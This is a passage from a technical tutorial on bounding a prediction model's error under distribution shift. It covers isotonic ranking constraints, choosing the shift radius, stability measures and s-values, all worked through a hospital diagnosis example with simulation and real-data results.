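Another option is to clip the weights. Suppose again that a condition affects 0.1% of the first hospital's patients and 3% of the second's, so its density ratio is 30. Clipping that ratio to 10 counts these patients as only 1% of the second hospital's population, which is two percentage points too few. Even if the model misdiagnoses them all, the error estimate is at most two points too low, so adding two points is enough to offset the clipping. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) uses this kind of correction for prediction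 intervals and estimates the bias from clipping on a separate sample.

The analyst can also replace each weight with a confidence interval and take the worst case over the intervals, as in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Dobriban and colleagues, 2021). If each weight in the example might be 0.15 higher or lower, the worst case raises the weights of B and D and lowers those of C and E, which gives a bound of 10.2%. This is a good choice when the intervals are trustworthy, but such intervals are hard to obtain for whole medical records.

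A prediction of the loss, m(x), can reduce the bias as well. The analyst averages m(x) over the target records, then adds the weighted average of loss − m(x) over the source. This *doubly robust* estimate has a bias of

E_P[ (w(x) − w0(x)) (R(x) − m(x)) ],

which is zero if either w0 or m is exactly right. With the wrong weights above and predictions shrunk halfway to the average, the estimate is 11.5%. That removes half of the bias, but the estimate is still below the true 13.75%. Lee and Ma study a version of this method for training models.

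None of these corrections helps with patients who have no counterpart in the source. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers models that may decline to predict for some cases. The analyst wants to certify that the model answers at least a share β of target cases and that at most a share α of its answers are wrong. Even if it never errs on familiar cases, the share of unfamiliar ones cannot exceed

1 − (1 − α)β.

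For α = 10% and β = 90%, the limit is 19%. Beyond it, certification is impossible with any number of source labels.

### Trusting only the ranking

Gui and colleagues assume that w0 correctly ranks patients by how over-represented they are in the target, but allow its values to be wrong. The true density ratio must then be a non-decreasing function of w0. They add this isotonic constraint to one of the earlier limits, such as a KL radius or a range for the density ratio, and the uncertainty set contains the targets that satisfy both.

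To compute the bound, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Fit w0 on source and target records that play no part in the later steps.
2. Compute w0 for each calibration patient and sort the patients by it.
3. Regress the losses on w0, requiring that the fitted values never fall as w0 rises. This is *isotonic regression*.
4. Solve the ordinary worst-case problem with the fitted values in place of the losses.

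Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the data in squared error. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by averaging neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose w0 ranks the five groups from A, the lowest, to E, the highest. Their error rates in that order are 6%, 25%, 4%, 13% and 2%, and the algorithm runs as follows:

- 25% is above 6%, so A and B can stay as they are.
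- 4% is below 25%, so B and C are pooled at 14.5%.
- 13% is below 14.5%, so D joins them and the average becomes 14%.
- 2% is below 14%, so E joins too and the average becomes 11%.
- 11% is above 6%, so the algorithm stops.

The fitted risks are 6%, 11%, 11%, 11% and 11%. If the density ratio must lie between 0.5 and 2, the bound is half the source risk plus half the average fitted risk of the riskiest third:

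0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 11% = 10.5%.

The bound was 15.1% without the ranking. With the ranking, the worst target has 10% of its patients in group A and 22.5% in each of the other groups. Its share of group B can't increase unless the shares of C, D and E increase by at least as much, and the model does better on those three groups on average.

The ranking also makes the bound much less sensitive to the limit on the shift.

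| Limit on the shift | Bound without the ranking | Bound with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio from 0.5 to 2 | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| KL radius 0.1 | 13.9% | 10.8% |
| KL radius 0.895 | 22% | 11% |
| Subpopulation, α = 0.5 | 16.4% | 11% |
| No limit | 25% | 11% |

The bound cannot exceed 11%, the highest fitted risk, whatever the limit. Gui and colleagues make a related point about small KL balls. In the earlier shortcut for the excess risk, √(2ρ Var), the isotonic constraint replaces the variance of the actual risks with that of the fitted risks. In the example, the variance falls from 70 to 4 squared percentage points, so a radius 17.5 times as large gives the same small excess risk.

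### Why the fitted risks give the right answer

The calculation in step 4 doesn't mention the isotonic constraint, yet it gives the exact worst case under it. This is Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Gui and colleagues. Write π(R) for the isotonic fit to the risk R. The theorem states that

worst-case excess risk of R with the isotonic constraint = worst-case excess risk of π(R) without it.

This result requires the two conditions given earlier: the set of allowed weights contains the source, and making the weights less spread out never removes a target from the set. Without them, the right-hand side is still an upper bound.

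The proof first shows that, for any weights w that never fall as w0 rises,

E_P[w R] ≤ E_P[w π(R)].

The actual error rates of the pooled groups B, C, D and E differ from the fitted 11% by +14, −7, +2 and −9 points. The running totals of these differences are 14, 7, 9 and 0. Because none is negative, the errors above the fitted value come early in the ranking, where the weights are lower. Non-decreasing weights therefore make the weighted sum of the differences zero or negative, so no target allowed by the constraint can have a higher risk than the fitted values give it.

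The proof that the bound is attained uses the earlier result that the worst weights can always rise with the risk. Here the risk is π(R), which never falls as w0 rises, so these weights satisfy the isotonic constraint. They are also equal for patients in the same pooled block. Within a block, the actual and fitted risks have the same average, so both give the same weighted risk.

Gui and colleagues note that when the ranking comes from w0, only the average risk at each value of w0 matters, so the analyst can regress the losses on that single number instead of estimating the risk for every kind of medical record. This is a major advantage over the two-stage estimator in the previous section, which needs an accurate regression on every attribute that may change.

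### Why noisy losses do little harm

*Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) describes isotonic regression as a kind of histogram in which the data determine the bins. Inside each bin, losses of 0 and 1 become an average. Suppose ten patients, in order of w0, have the losses

0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

Pooling gives one patient a fitted risk of 0, the next four 25%, the next three 33.3% and the last two 50%. With a density ratio between 0.5 and 2, the bound is 36.7%, compared with 60% from the raw losses. If all ten patients had a risk of 30%, the correct bound would be 30%, so pooling removes only some of the noise. As the sample grows, the bins also grow and their averages vary less. In the coin-toss example, where the raw-loss estimate is inconsistent, all the fitted risks would approach 50% and the estimated excess risk would approach zero.

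A non-decreasing weight function cannot single out the misdiagnosed patients. If it gives one of them more weight, it must give at least as much to every patient ranked higher, and most of those patients may have been diagnosed correctly.

Gui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3/n, the estimate of the worst-case excess risk is within

C × ( complexity + √(log n / n) )

of the true value. C is a constant, and the complexity term measures how closely the allowed weight functions can follow random noise. The theorem requires a ceiling on the weights. With a single score such as w0, the error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/2), like that of an ordinary average.

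The analyst can also order patients by several features. In a *componentwise order*, one patient ranks above another only if they are at least as high on every feature. This would suit a hospital known to treat older and sicker patients, even if it has supplied no records. Under some conditions on how the features are distributed, the error with d ≥ 2 features shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/d). Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many patients when the order uses two features, and 32 times as many when it uses five.

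### When the ranking does not help, and when it is wrong

If the risk already rises with w0, as it does when the groups are ranked E, C, A, D, B, the isotonic fit leaves the risks unchanged and the bound stays at 15.1%. Judging by the unlabelled data, the second hospital then has more of the patients on whom the model does badly, so a high bound is appropriate. With the opposite ranking, the fit pools all five groups at 10% and the worst-case excess risk is zero.

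A wrong ranking can make the bound fail. Suppose w0 again ranks the groups from A to E, but the target has twice the source's share of group B and three quarters of the source's share of every other group. These ratios are all between 0.5 and 2, yet the true risk is 13.75%, above the bound of 10.5%.

Gui and colleagues' Proposition B.2 gives the correction needed. If the true ratio w satisfies the limit on the shift, the true excess risk is at most the isotonic worst case plus

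E_P[ (w − π(w)) (R − π(R)) ],

where π(w) is the isotonic fit to the true ratio. In order from A to E, the true ratios are 0.75, 2, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. The fit keeps 0.75 for A and pools the rest at 1.0625. The correction is

0.2 × [ 0.9375 × 14 + (−0.3125) × (−7 + 2 − 9) ] = 3.5 percentage points,

which raises the bound to 14.0%, just above the true risk.

An analyst who knew w could calculate the target risk directly, so this formula is mainly useful for understanding when the method fails. The correction is zero if either the true ratio or the risk follows the ranking. A large correction requires both to depart from the ranking in the same places, as they do in group B.

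Some errors in the ranking are easy to find. Counting the second hospital's records would show that group B makes up 40% of its patients. With whole records, the analyst could divide patients into bins by w0 and check that the ratio of target to source patients rises from bin to bin. But the constraint also requires patients with the same w0 to have the same true ratio, and this check can miss important violations of that requirement.

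For example, suppose the classifier uses only age and gives older patients a higher w0. Groups A and B then share a score, and the bound for a density ratio between 0.5 and 2 is 12.75%. Now suppose group B makes up 40% of the second hospital's patients, group A 10%, and the other groups a sixth each. Half of its patients are older, compared with 40% at the first hospital, so the ratio rises with the score as expected. Yet the true risk is 13.8%, because the extra older patients all come from group B.

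*Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) applies isotonic regression to the weights instead of the losses. In the hospital example, the analyst would regress the label "first hospital" or "second hospital" on w0 and convert the fitted probabilities into ratios. With enough records and a correct ranking, this corrects the values of w0 and estimates the target risk without taking a worst case. With the wrong ranking above, it pools groups B to E and gives 10.3%, again far below 13.75%. It also uses the target sample to set the size of each weight, which the method of Gui and colleagues leaves to the uncertainty set.

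### Tests on simulated data

Gui and colleagues tested four ways of making prediction intervals that should contain the true value for 90% of target cases. Conformal prediction sets the width from errors on held-out source cases, without allowing for a shift. Weighted conformal prediction reweights those cases by w0. The other two adjust the ordinary interval using the worst case over a KL ball, one with the isotonic constraint and one without. The simulations also included weighted conformal prediction with the true density ratio, which is unknown in practice.

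The simulated inputs had 20 features, which in the source were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the well-specified setting, the target had the same spread but its mean was 2 units away, so the KL divergence was 2. The logarithm of the density ratio is linear in the inputs in this setting, so logistic regression can learn it. The researchers fitted w0 on between 20 and 100 cases from each population. They used 500 source cases to train the intervals, another 500 source cases to estimate the worst case, and 500 target cases for testing.

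Ordinary intervals covered too few target cases. The coverage of weighted intervals approached 90% as more data improved w0. The KL ball alone gave the widest intervals and covered too many cases, even with the correct radius. With the isotonic constraint, coverage was very close to 90%, and the intervals were narrower than those from weighting with the true ratio. Gui and colleagues attribute this difference in width to the small effective sample size under weighting. The average squared weight in this setting is e⁴, or about 55, so 500 source cases give an effective sample size of only about nine.

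In the misspecified setting, the target also had a variance of 7 instead of 1 in the direction of the shift. Logistic regression cannot represent the resulting ratio, so more data did not make w0 accurate. Both ordinary and weighted intervals covered too few cases. The isotonic method covered slightly more than 90%, and its intervals were about as wide as those computed with the true ratio.

This is a harder test of the ranking than it may appear. If s is the position along the direction of the shift, the logarithm of the true ratio is 3s²/7 + 2s/7 plus a constant, which falls until s = −1/3 and then rises. A logistic regression that finds the right direction gives a w0 that rises throughout, so the ranking is backwards for s < −1/3, where about 19% of the target lies. The intervals still worked, as Proposition B.2 allows when errors in the ranking are only weakly related to the risk, but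 they might have failed for a model that did badly on that 19%.

Without the isotonic constraint, intervals were much too wide across nearly the whole range of KL radii tested, including radii far below the true divergence. With the constraint, coverage and width changed slowly as the radius varied. Using a componentwise order on five of the 20 features gave results between the two, so a constraint that is merely plausible may recover only part of the gain.

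As the previous section noted, the method without the constraint used raw losses. If ordinary intervals miss 10% of source cases, a KL ball around the raw losses with a radius of only 0.044 allows the miss rate to reach 20%. The estimated excess is then 10 points, so the method targets a miss rate of zero. These results therefore probably overstate the benefit of the ranking itself.

### From white wine to red

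The same researchers tested the four methods on the Portuguese wine data, predicting a quality score from each wine's physical and chemical properties. The source was 4,898 white wines and the target was 1,599 red ones. They fitted w0 on 50 wines of each colour, used 1,900 white wines to train the intervals and another 1,900 to estimate the worst case, and kept 1,000 red wines for testing.

| Method | Coverage of red wines (aim: 90%) | Width |
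|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Too low | No allowance for the shift |
| Weighted by w0 | Too low | Depends on an inaccurate w0 |
| KL ball | Far above 90% | Extremely wide |
| KL ball with isotonic constraint | About 90% | Moderate |

To check the ranking, the researchers estimated the density ratio a second time with a kernel method, using all the wines. When they plotted this estimate against w0, the two roughly rose together. This is encouraging, although the kernel estimate may also have errors with so many measurements per wine.

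They also used the kernel method to estimate the KL radius, and took the median of 1,000 estimates, 0.895. For each estimate, they fitted the ratio on a random 80% of each colour and averaged ŵ log ŵ over white wines, where ŵ is the estimated ratio. This required no quality scores for red wines, but each estimate used measurements of about 1,280 red wines, while w0 used only 50. A hospital with 50 unlabelled records could fit a ranking in the same way but could not estimate the radius as precisely.

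The isotonic method's coverage stayed close to the intended level for radii from 0.02 to 2. Without the constraint, coverage approached 100% before the radius reached 0.1, consistent with the calculation above.

### Building the set around the target's inputs

Unlabelled records can also restrict the density ratio through averages. Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratio, requiring its estimates to average 1 over the source. They can also require the weighted source to match the target's averages on chosen features, such as age. On real data with natural shifts, their bound on the target risk held in all but one case. In that case, its coverage across splits of the data closely followed the size of the change in the labels, which the method assumes does not occur.

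An analyst can add the same kind of condition to the worst-case problem. Suppose the second hospital reveals only that 28% of its patients are older. With the density ratio between 0.5 and 2, the worst mix is 10% from group A, 18% from B, 22% from C, 40% from D and 10% from E. The bound falls from 15.1% to 11.4%, and the calculation needs no classifier or individual records. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) uses a related idea for prediction intervals. Its method estimates only certain averages that depend on the ratio, instead of the whole function, and performs better than existing methods on data with many features.

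Another approach is to move the centre of the uncertainty set. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) do this for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error in one environment, such as a simulator, and must then act in another. They estimate how the new environment behaves, using a small sample from it and known limits on how far it differs from the old one. A set centred on this estimate can be smaller than one centred on the old environment and still contain the new one.

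In the hospital example, the second hospital's counted patient mix has a total variation distance of 0.12 from the first hospital's. A set around the first hospital's mix needs at least that radius to include the second's, which gives a bound of 12.8% if all patients belong to the known groups. A set of radius 0.05 around the counted mix gives 10.4%. That radius is generous for 1,000 records, since sampling error would typically move the mix by only 0.02 to 0.03. Unlike the hospital, Awad and colleagues have a target sample that includes the outcome of each action.

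*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) also allows the labels to change. It builds a reference population from the target's inputs and the source's distribution of labels given inputs. The uncertainty set contains the distributions close to both this reference and the source. For the counted patient mix, the reference has a risk of 9.2%. A KL ball of radius 0.01 around it, in which both inputs and labels can change, gives a bound of 13.5%. A ball around the source needs a radius of at least 0.041 to include the reference, and at that radius the bound is 19.6%.

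The target must lie in both balls. If every group's error rate doubled, for example, the risk would be 18.4%, which would put the second hospital outside the smaller ball. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that the target lies in both, so Kepplinger and Vidyashankar call this requirement a modelling condition. Their finite-sample guarantees require a bounded density ratio and apply to a simpler method that doesn't take the model's losses into account.

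If several hospitals have labelled data, the differences between them give some evidence about how labels may change. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) builds an uncertainty set from an estimate of the target's inputs and mixtures of the label distributions from several sources. Suppose a third hospital has the same error rates as the first, except that group B's is 45% instead of 25%. If the second hospital's labels follow some mixture of the first and third hospitals' label distributions, its risk with the counted patient mix is between 9.2% and 12.4%. A radius around the mixtures can allow for somewhat larger changes, but a 60% error rate in group B would be well outside the range seen at the labelled hospitals.

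## Setting the size of the shift

Every bound so far depends on a number the analyst supplies. In the five-group example, a KL radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 13.9% and a radius of 0.895 gives 22%. The first hospital's data cannot show which radius is right, because they contain nothing about the second hospital. Hongseok Namkoong, Yuanzhe Ma and Peter Glynn, in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call a principled choice of this number a longstanding open problem. Analysts approach it in four main ways.

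| Method | What the analyst needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the divergence | Unlabelled records from the target | It is noisy with many variables and misses changes in the labels |
| Use past shifts as a yardstick | Data from several sites, years or groups | The next shift may be larger, or of another kind |
| Choose a smallest subpopulation | A decision about whom the model must serve | The target may not resemble any part of the source |
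| Find the smallest shift that breaks a limit | A largest acceptable loss | Somebody still has to judge whether that shift is plausible |

### Estimating the divergence from unlabelled records

If the second hospital supplies records without diagnoses, the analyst can estimate how far its patient mix is from the first hospital's, as Gui and colleagues did for red and white wines. The mix counted in the previous section (12% from group A, 16% from B, 20% from C, 24% from D and 28% from E) has a KL divergence of 0.041 from the source. A ball of that radius gives a bound of 12.5%. An analyst who uses the counts only to set a radius loses the direction of the shift, which importance weighting used to estimate a risk of 9.2%. The radius is more useful when the analyst can estimate the overall distance but doesn't trust the individual weights.

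The overall distance is also hard to estimate when there are many kinds of patient. With k kinds and m target records, chance alone adds about (k − 1)/(2m) to a divergence computed from counts, even if the source shares are known exactly. With 1,000 records, this is 0.002 for five kinds but 0.05 for 100 kinds, which is more than the real shift in the example. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) expect that reweighting by density ratios will usually be impossible in high dimensions, and estimating the divergence relies on the same ratios.

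A classifier reduces this noise by smoothing, but it can then miss real differences. In the earlier hospital, 40% of patients are in group B, 10% are in A and a sixth are in each of the other groups. A classifier that uses only age would find a divergence of 0.020, when the true one is 0.117. Using 0.020 as the radius gives a bound of 11.7%, which is below the hospital's actual risk of 13.8%.

Any estimate made from inputs alone also misses a conditional shift. The earlier hospital, where group B had more unrecorded immune conditions, had the same patient mix as the source, so its estimated divergence would be close to zero even though its risk was 14%.

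### Past shifts as a yardstick

Suppose the developers have already compared the first hospital with 19 others. They could set the radius to the largest divergence they found. If the next hospital is no more likely than any of the 19 to diverge most from the first, the chance that it exceeds this radius is at most 1 in 20. With only four past hospitals, the chance is at most 1 in 5. This assumes the next hospital is like a random draw from the same pool, which fails if, for example, the developers began with hospitals similar to their own.

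The past shifts must also be of the same kind as the new one. In the replication projects that Jin and colleagues analysed, the shift between an American site and one abroad tended to be larger than the shift between two American sites. A shift size estimated from one country's hospitals could therefore be too small for a hospital in another country.

A single fixed radius may not suit all conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that a radius tuned for average validation loss can fail when conditions change abruptly, while one that is safe in volatile periods can be needlessly cautious in calm ones. Its method trains a neural network to predict the radius from current conditions. In a test on investment portfolios, the predicted radius was smaller than a fixed one and kept much of its performance. *Mixed-feature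 Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead derives the radius from estimates of how likely each feature is to change, which experts may be able to supply.

Cauchois and colleagues offer a method for analysts who have only one source. They work with prediction sets, which are sets of labels meant to contain the true label with a stated probability, and look for parts of the source where those sets do badly.

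1. Choose a smallest share of the data to protect, such as a third, and a target coverage, such as 95%.
2. Draw many random directions, each of which is a weighted sum of the inputs.
3. Along each direction, find the band of cases that contains at least the chosen share and in which the prediction sets miss most often.
4. Enlarge the prediction sets until they reach the target coverage in the worst band for most directions, such as 95% of them.
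5. Find the divergence radius for which sets of this size would be just large enough.

A faster version regresses the model's errors on the inputs to find one bad direction, then carries out the remaining steps on separate data. In the five-group example, if the only large subset considered is the older patients, whose risk is 15.5%, the same idea gives a KL radius of 0.19, the smallest at which the bound reaches 15.5%.

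The researchers tested these procedures on new versions of standard image collections, which other researchers had built by following the original instructions. Ordinary prediction sets built for 95% coverage contained the right label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images. On the new ImageNet images, sets built for 90% coverage contained it for 80%. The enlarged sets had higher coverage for every method of choosing the direction, and they were not much larger than the ordinary sets. Nobody had designed the new collections to differ from the originals, so this is good evidence that variation within a dataset can be a useful guide to mild, unplanned changes.

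In another experiment, on nine tabular datasets, Cauchois and colleagues fixed a chi-squared radius of 0.01 and reweighted the test data to create shifts of various strengths. Average coverage exceeded its target on five of the datasets, including one where the divergence was 3.65, far above the radius. A radius that is too small therefore does not always cause harm, because the actual shift may not be in a direction that hurts the model.

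Cauchois and colleagues describe their method of estimating the shift as heuristic and leave the right level of robustness as an open question. They reason that future data might well shift as much as the current data vary. That is a sensible reason not to choose a smaller radius, but it doesn't limit how large the next shift could be. For instance, if the first hospital has treated only adults, no subset of its data can show how the model would perform on children.

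### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

To size the conditional shift from the shift in the inputs, the analyst has to put both on the standardised scale that Jin and colleagues used in the comparison described earlier. For an average loss, their measure of conditional shift is

| E_T[loss − R(x)] | / (standard deviation of loss − R(x) in the source).

The numerator is the part of the change in risk that the change in inputs does not explain. The change in inputs is measured by dividing the difference between the two populations' averages of each variable by that variable's standard deviation in the source, then taking the root mean square over all the variables.

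Across pairs of sites, the two measures tended to rise together. The researchers built 95% prediction intervals by assuming that the conditional measure is no larger than the input measure, which was usually true. These intervals reached their intended coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst case over a KL ball also reached it but were much wider, even though the researchers set the radius using data that an analyst would not normally have. When they used results from other experiments at the same sites to set the ratio between the two measures, coverage was close to 95% and the intervals were nearly as narrow as with the true ratio.

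To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues propose a model of random shifts, which divides the population into many small pieces and multiplies the probability of each by an independent random factor. No direction is special, so the average of every standardised variable moves by a similar amount, recorded or not. The conditional measure tends to be the smaller of the two because part of the variation in outcomes comes from the random assignment of treatments, which does not shift.

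We can apply the rule to the hospital with the counted mix. Older patients make up 28% of its patients, compared with 40% at the first hospital, a difference of 0.245 standard deviations. The share tested is 40% at both, so that difference is 0. The root mean square of the two differences is 0.173. In the source, the standard deviation of loss − R(x) is 0.288, so the allowance for conditional shift is 0.173 × 0.288, or 5.0 percentage points. Adding it to the weighted estimate of 9.2% gives 14.2%. The allowance depends on the choice of variables, and would be 4.1 points if the analyst had recorded membership of each of the five groups instead of age and testing.

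The rule can also fail for a single hospital. At the hospital with the source's patient mix and a risk of 14%, the input measure would reflect only sampling noise. With 1,000 records from each hospital, it would be about 0.045, which gives an allowance of 1.3 points, but the actual conditional shift was 4 points. Hospitals vary more than the laboratories in that study, so an analyst would want evidence from earlier pairs of hospitals before relying on the rule.

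### Choosing a smallest subpopulation from the model's purpose

The model's purpose can sometimes determine the size of the set. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer might decide to guarantee good performance for every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data. The developer can also base the size on particular groups. In Li and colleagues' data on warfarin dosing, a developer might want the model to work for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups is 5% of the data, so the developer sets α to 5%. The resulting bound covers every group at least that large, including groups the developer did not specify.

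Basing α on the smallest group's share of the data is a reasonable way to decide whom a model must serve within the source population. It is harder to justify for a separate hospital, because the size of a minority in one dataset is unrelated to how much another hospital's patients differ. The value also depends on whom the study recruited. With half as many patients from the smallest group, α would be about 2.5%, though the need to protect those patients would be the same.

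A small share also has drawbacks, because it loosens the bound and makes the estimate less precise. In the five-group example, an α of 5% gives a bound of 25%, the same as with no limit on the shift. In a calibration sample of 1,000, the worst 5% is only 50 patients, and if their risk is 25%, its standard error is about 6 points.

### Reversing the question

An analyst who cannot defend a particular shift size can instead set the largest acceptable loss and find the smallest shift that would push the loss above it. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to decide how much error they can tolerate than whether a KL divergence of 0.1 is plausible. Asiaee and colleagues' tipping point for the outcome cap Λ, described earlier, applies the same idea to labels.

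For subpopulation sets, Li and colleagues define the threshold share

α* = the smallest α for which the worst-case risk is at most the limit.

Suppose the second hospital will accept a risk of 14%. The worst 60% of the first hospital's patients have a risk of 14.7%, and the worst 80% have a risk of 12%. Between these shares, the worst-case risk is 4% + 6.4%/α, which equals 14% when α is 0.64. So every subpopulation that makes up at least 64% of the first hospital's patients has a risk of 14% or less, but some slightly smaller subpopulation exceeds 14%. The model's α* is therefore 0.64, and a lower value would be better. Li and colleagues would consider this model brittle, since its risk can exceed the accepted level on a majority of the first hospital's patients.

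Namkoong and colleagues measure *stability* by the smallest KL divergence that brings the risk to a limit y:

I(y) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }.

It has a dual with a single unknown,

I(y) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of ( λy − log E_P[exp(λR)] ),

which follows from the inequality used earlier for KL balls. (Here λ multiplies the risk, whereas the earlier λ divided it.) For a limit of 14%, the best λ is about 0.050 per percentage point and the stability is 0.103. In the patient mix that attains it, group B makes up 38% of the patients, and a doctor may well know whether that group's share could nearly double.

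*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) converts the divergence to a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is exp(−KL) for the smallest shift that changes a conclusion, so a value near 1 means that a small shift is enough to change it. It was developed for the sign of a statistic, such as a treatment effect, but the analyst can apply it to the risk minus the limit. In the example, the s-value is exp(−0.103), or 0.90. It is 0 if no shift can raise the risk above the limit.

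The researchers intend the s-value mainly for ranking. For readers who want a cutoff, they suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning sign, though they say the cutoff should depend on the shifts one expects. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.51, at which the risk in the example could reach 19.1%, so the model would count as unstable for any limit between 10% and 19.1%. The recommendation is based on the researchers' experience and can't replace evidence about hospitals.

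Gupta and Rothenhäusler also compute s-values for a change in one variable when the distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. For a job-training programme, they found that a change in participants' ages alone could reverse the sign of the estimated average effect on earnings. They suggest collecting data from the target population on the variables the estimate is most sensitive to. In the hospital example, the risk reaches 14% if the share of older patients rises from 40% to 84%, or if the share tested rises from 40% to 67%. The s-value is 0.67 for age and 0.87 for testing, so the second hospital should check its testing rate first.

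The table gives the smallest shift that brings the risk to 14% under several measures.

| What may change, and its measure | Smallest shift that reaches 14% |
|---|---|
| Patient mix, by subpopulation share | A subpopulation of 64% |
| Patient mix, by KL divergence | 0.103 |
| Patient mix, by total variation, known groups only | 0.174 |
| Patient mix, by density ratio between 1/Γ and Γ | Γ = 1.72 |
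| Age distribution only | Older patients rise from 40% to 84% |
| Share tested only | Rises from 40% to 67% |
| Labels given inputs, by the cap Λ | Λ = 1.4 |

Which shift is smallest depends on the measure. Replacing 17.4% of the patients, all from group E, with group B patients is the smallest change by total variation, but its KL divergence is 0.181. An analyst who reports a single tolerance should therefore also report the patient mix that attains it.

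### The small-shift rule

The earlier shortcut for small KL radii extends to any f-divergence whose function f has a second derivative at 1. Write the density ratio as w = 1 + h, where h averages zero over the source. Expanding f around 1 gives

E_P[f(w)] ≈ f(1) + f′(1) E_P[h] + ½ f″(1) E_P[h²] = ½ f″(1) E_P[h²],

because f(1) and E_P[h] are both zero. A radius of ρ therefore limits E_P[h²] to about 2ρ/f″(1). The excess risk is

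E_P[hR] = E_P[ h (R − E_P[R]) ] ≤ √( E_P[h²] Var_P(R) ),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Combining the two,

worst-case excess risk ≈ √( 2ρ Var_P(R) / f″(1) ).

The worst h is proportional to R − E_P[R], so the density ratio rises in a straight line with the risk. For KL, f″(1) is 1, which gives the shortcut. For the chi-squared divergence with f(t) = (t − 1)², it is 2. Reversing the formula gives the tolerable radius for a limit L:

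ρ* ≈ f″(1) (L − E_P[R])² / ( 2 Var_P(R) ).

Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove the KL version in terms of the s-value. In the example, Var_P(R) is 0.007 and the gap between the limit and the source risk is 0.04, so ρ* is about 0.04²/(2 × 0.007), or 0.114. The exact value is 0.103, so the formula slightly overstates the model's robustness.

The isotonic fit lowers the variance to 0.0004, which makes the tolerable radius for a small excess about 17.5 times as large. The exact KL radii are as follows.

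| Excess risk | Radius without the ranking | Radius with the ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.00007 | 0.0013 | 18 |
| 0.5 points | 0.0018 | 0.037 | 21 |
| 1 point | 0.0069 | 0.223 | 32 |
| 4 points | 0.103 | No radius is large enough | |

The factor of 17.5 is accurate only for very small excesses. The bound that uses the ranking never exceeds 11%, so if the ranking is right, the error stays below the 14% limit at any radius.

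Without the ranking, the KL formula understates the bound in this example by less than a point at every radius until the bound reaches its ceiling of 25%, at a radius of about 1.6. Beyond that radius, the formula keeps rising while the true bound stays at 25%. The chi-squared formula is exact up to an excess of 8.75 points. Above that, it is too high because it would require a negative weight on the safest group.

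The formula can be much too low when a rare kind of patient has a very high risk. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10% of ordinary patients and everyone with a condition that affects 0.1% of the source population. The variance of the risk is only 0.0008, so at a KL radius of 0.1 the formula gives an excess risk of 1.3 points. The exact figure is 3.3 points, because the condition is more than 37 times as common in the worst target population as in the source. An analyst should therefore use the formula to understand what the bound depends on, and compute the tolerance from the dual.

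### Estimating the tolerance and testing it

The tolerance depends on R(x), which the analyst has to estimate. Both Namkoong et al. and Gupta and Rothenhäusler put predicted risks into the dual without the correction used in the two-stage estimator. If a regression shrinks its predictions halfway towards the average, the estimated stability for the 14% limit is 0.395, nearly four times the true value. Using raw losses instead of predictions gives 0.008. Errors in the regression can therefore change the answer far more than sampling noise in a large dataset.

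Stability is also harder to estimate at high limits when losses have no maximum, as with waiting times. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, when extreme losses become exponentially rarer, estimates converge at the usual rate of n^(−1/2) only for moderate limits. For higher limits, every estimator converges more slowly because the answer depends on events that rarely appear in the sample. This result doesn't apply to the sepsis model, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

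The same researchers tested stability on American health survey data. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had recently visited a doctor. They then computed how far the distribution of a few core variables, such as employment and overnight hospital stays, would have to shift for the error rate to reach 44%, about three times its original level.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability |
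|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

On data from later years, up to 2018, the boosted trees became much less accurate, while the other two models kept their accuracy. The researchers attributed the decline to the boosted trees relying heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which had changed a lot. The stability measure had therefore identified the weakest model even though the ordinary error rates favoured it.

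The size of the differences in stability was less informative. The random forest's stability was much closer to the boosted trees' than to logistic regression's, yet the forest did about as well as logistic regression in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The experiment, with three models and one survey, supports using stability to look for a fragile model, but it doesn't show that a stability of 0.7 is enough.

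Reversing the question is most useful when the analyst has no good estimate of the shift's size. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares the two corresponding approaches to training. One minimises the worst loss within a fixed radius. The other, robust satisficing, sets a target loss and limits how quickly the loss can exceed it as the shift grows. When the shift's size is known but its direction is not, the paper's error bounds favour the fixed radius, which can use the known size directly. A hospital evaluating a model has a similar reason to compute the bound at the size of past shifts if it has measured them reliably. It can also compare those measurements with its tolerance of 0.103. If several earlier hospitals differed from the first by more than that, the 14% limit is not safe without further evidence about the direction of the shift.

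## Testing a bound where the target outcomes are known

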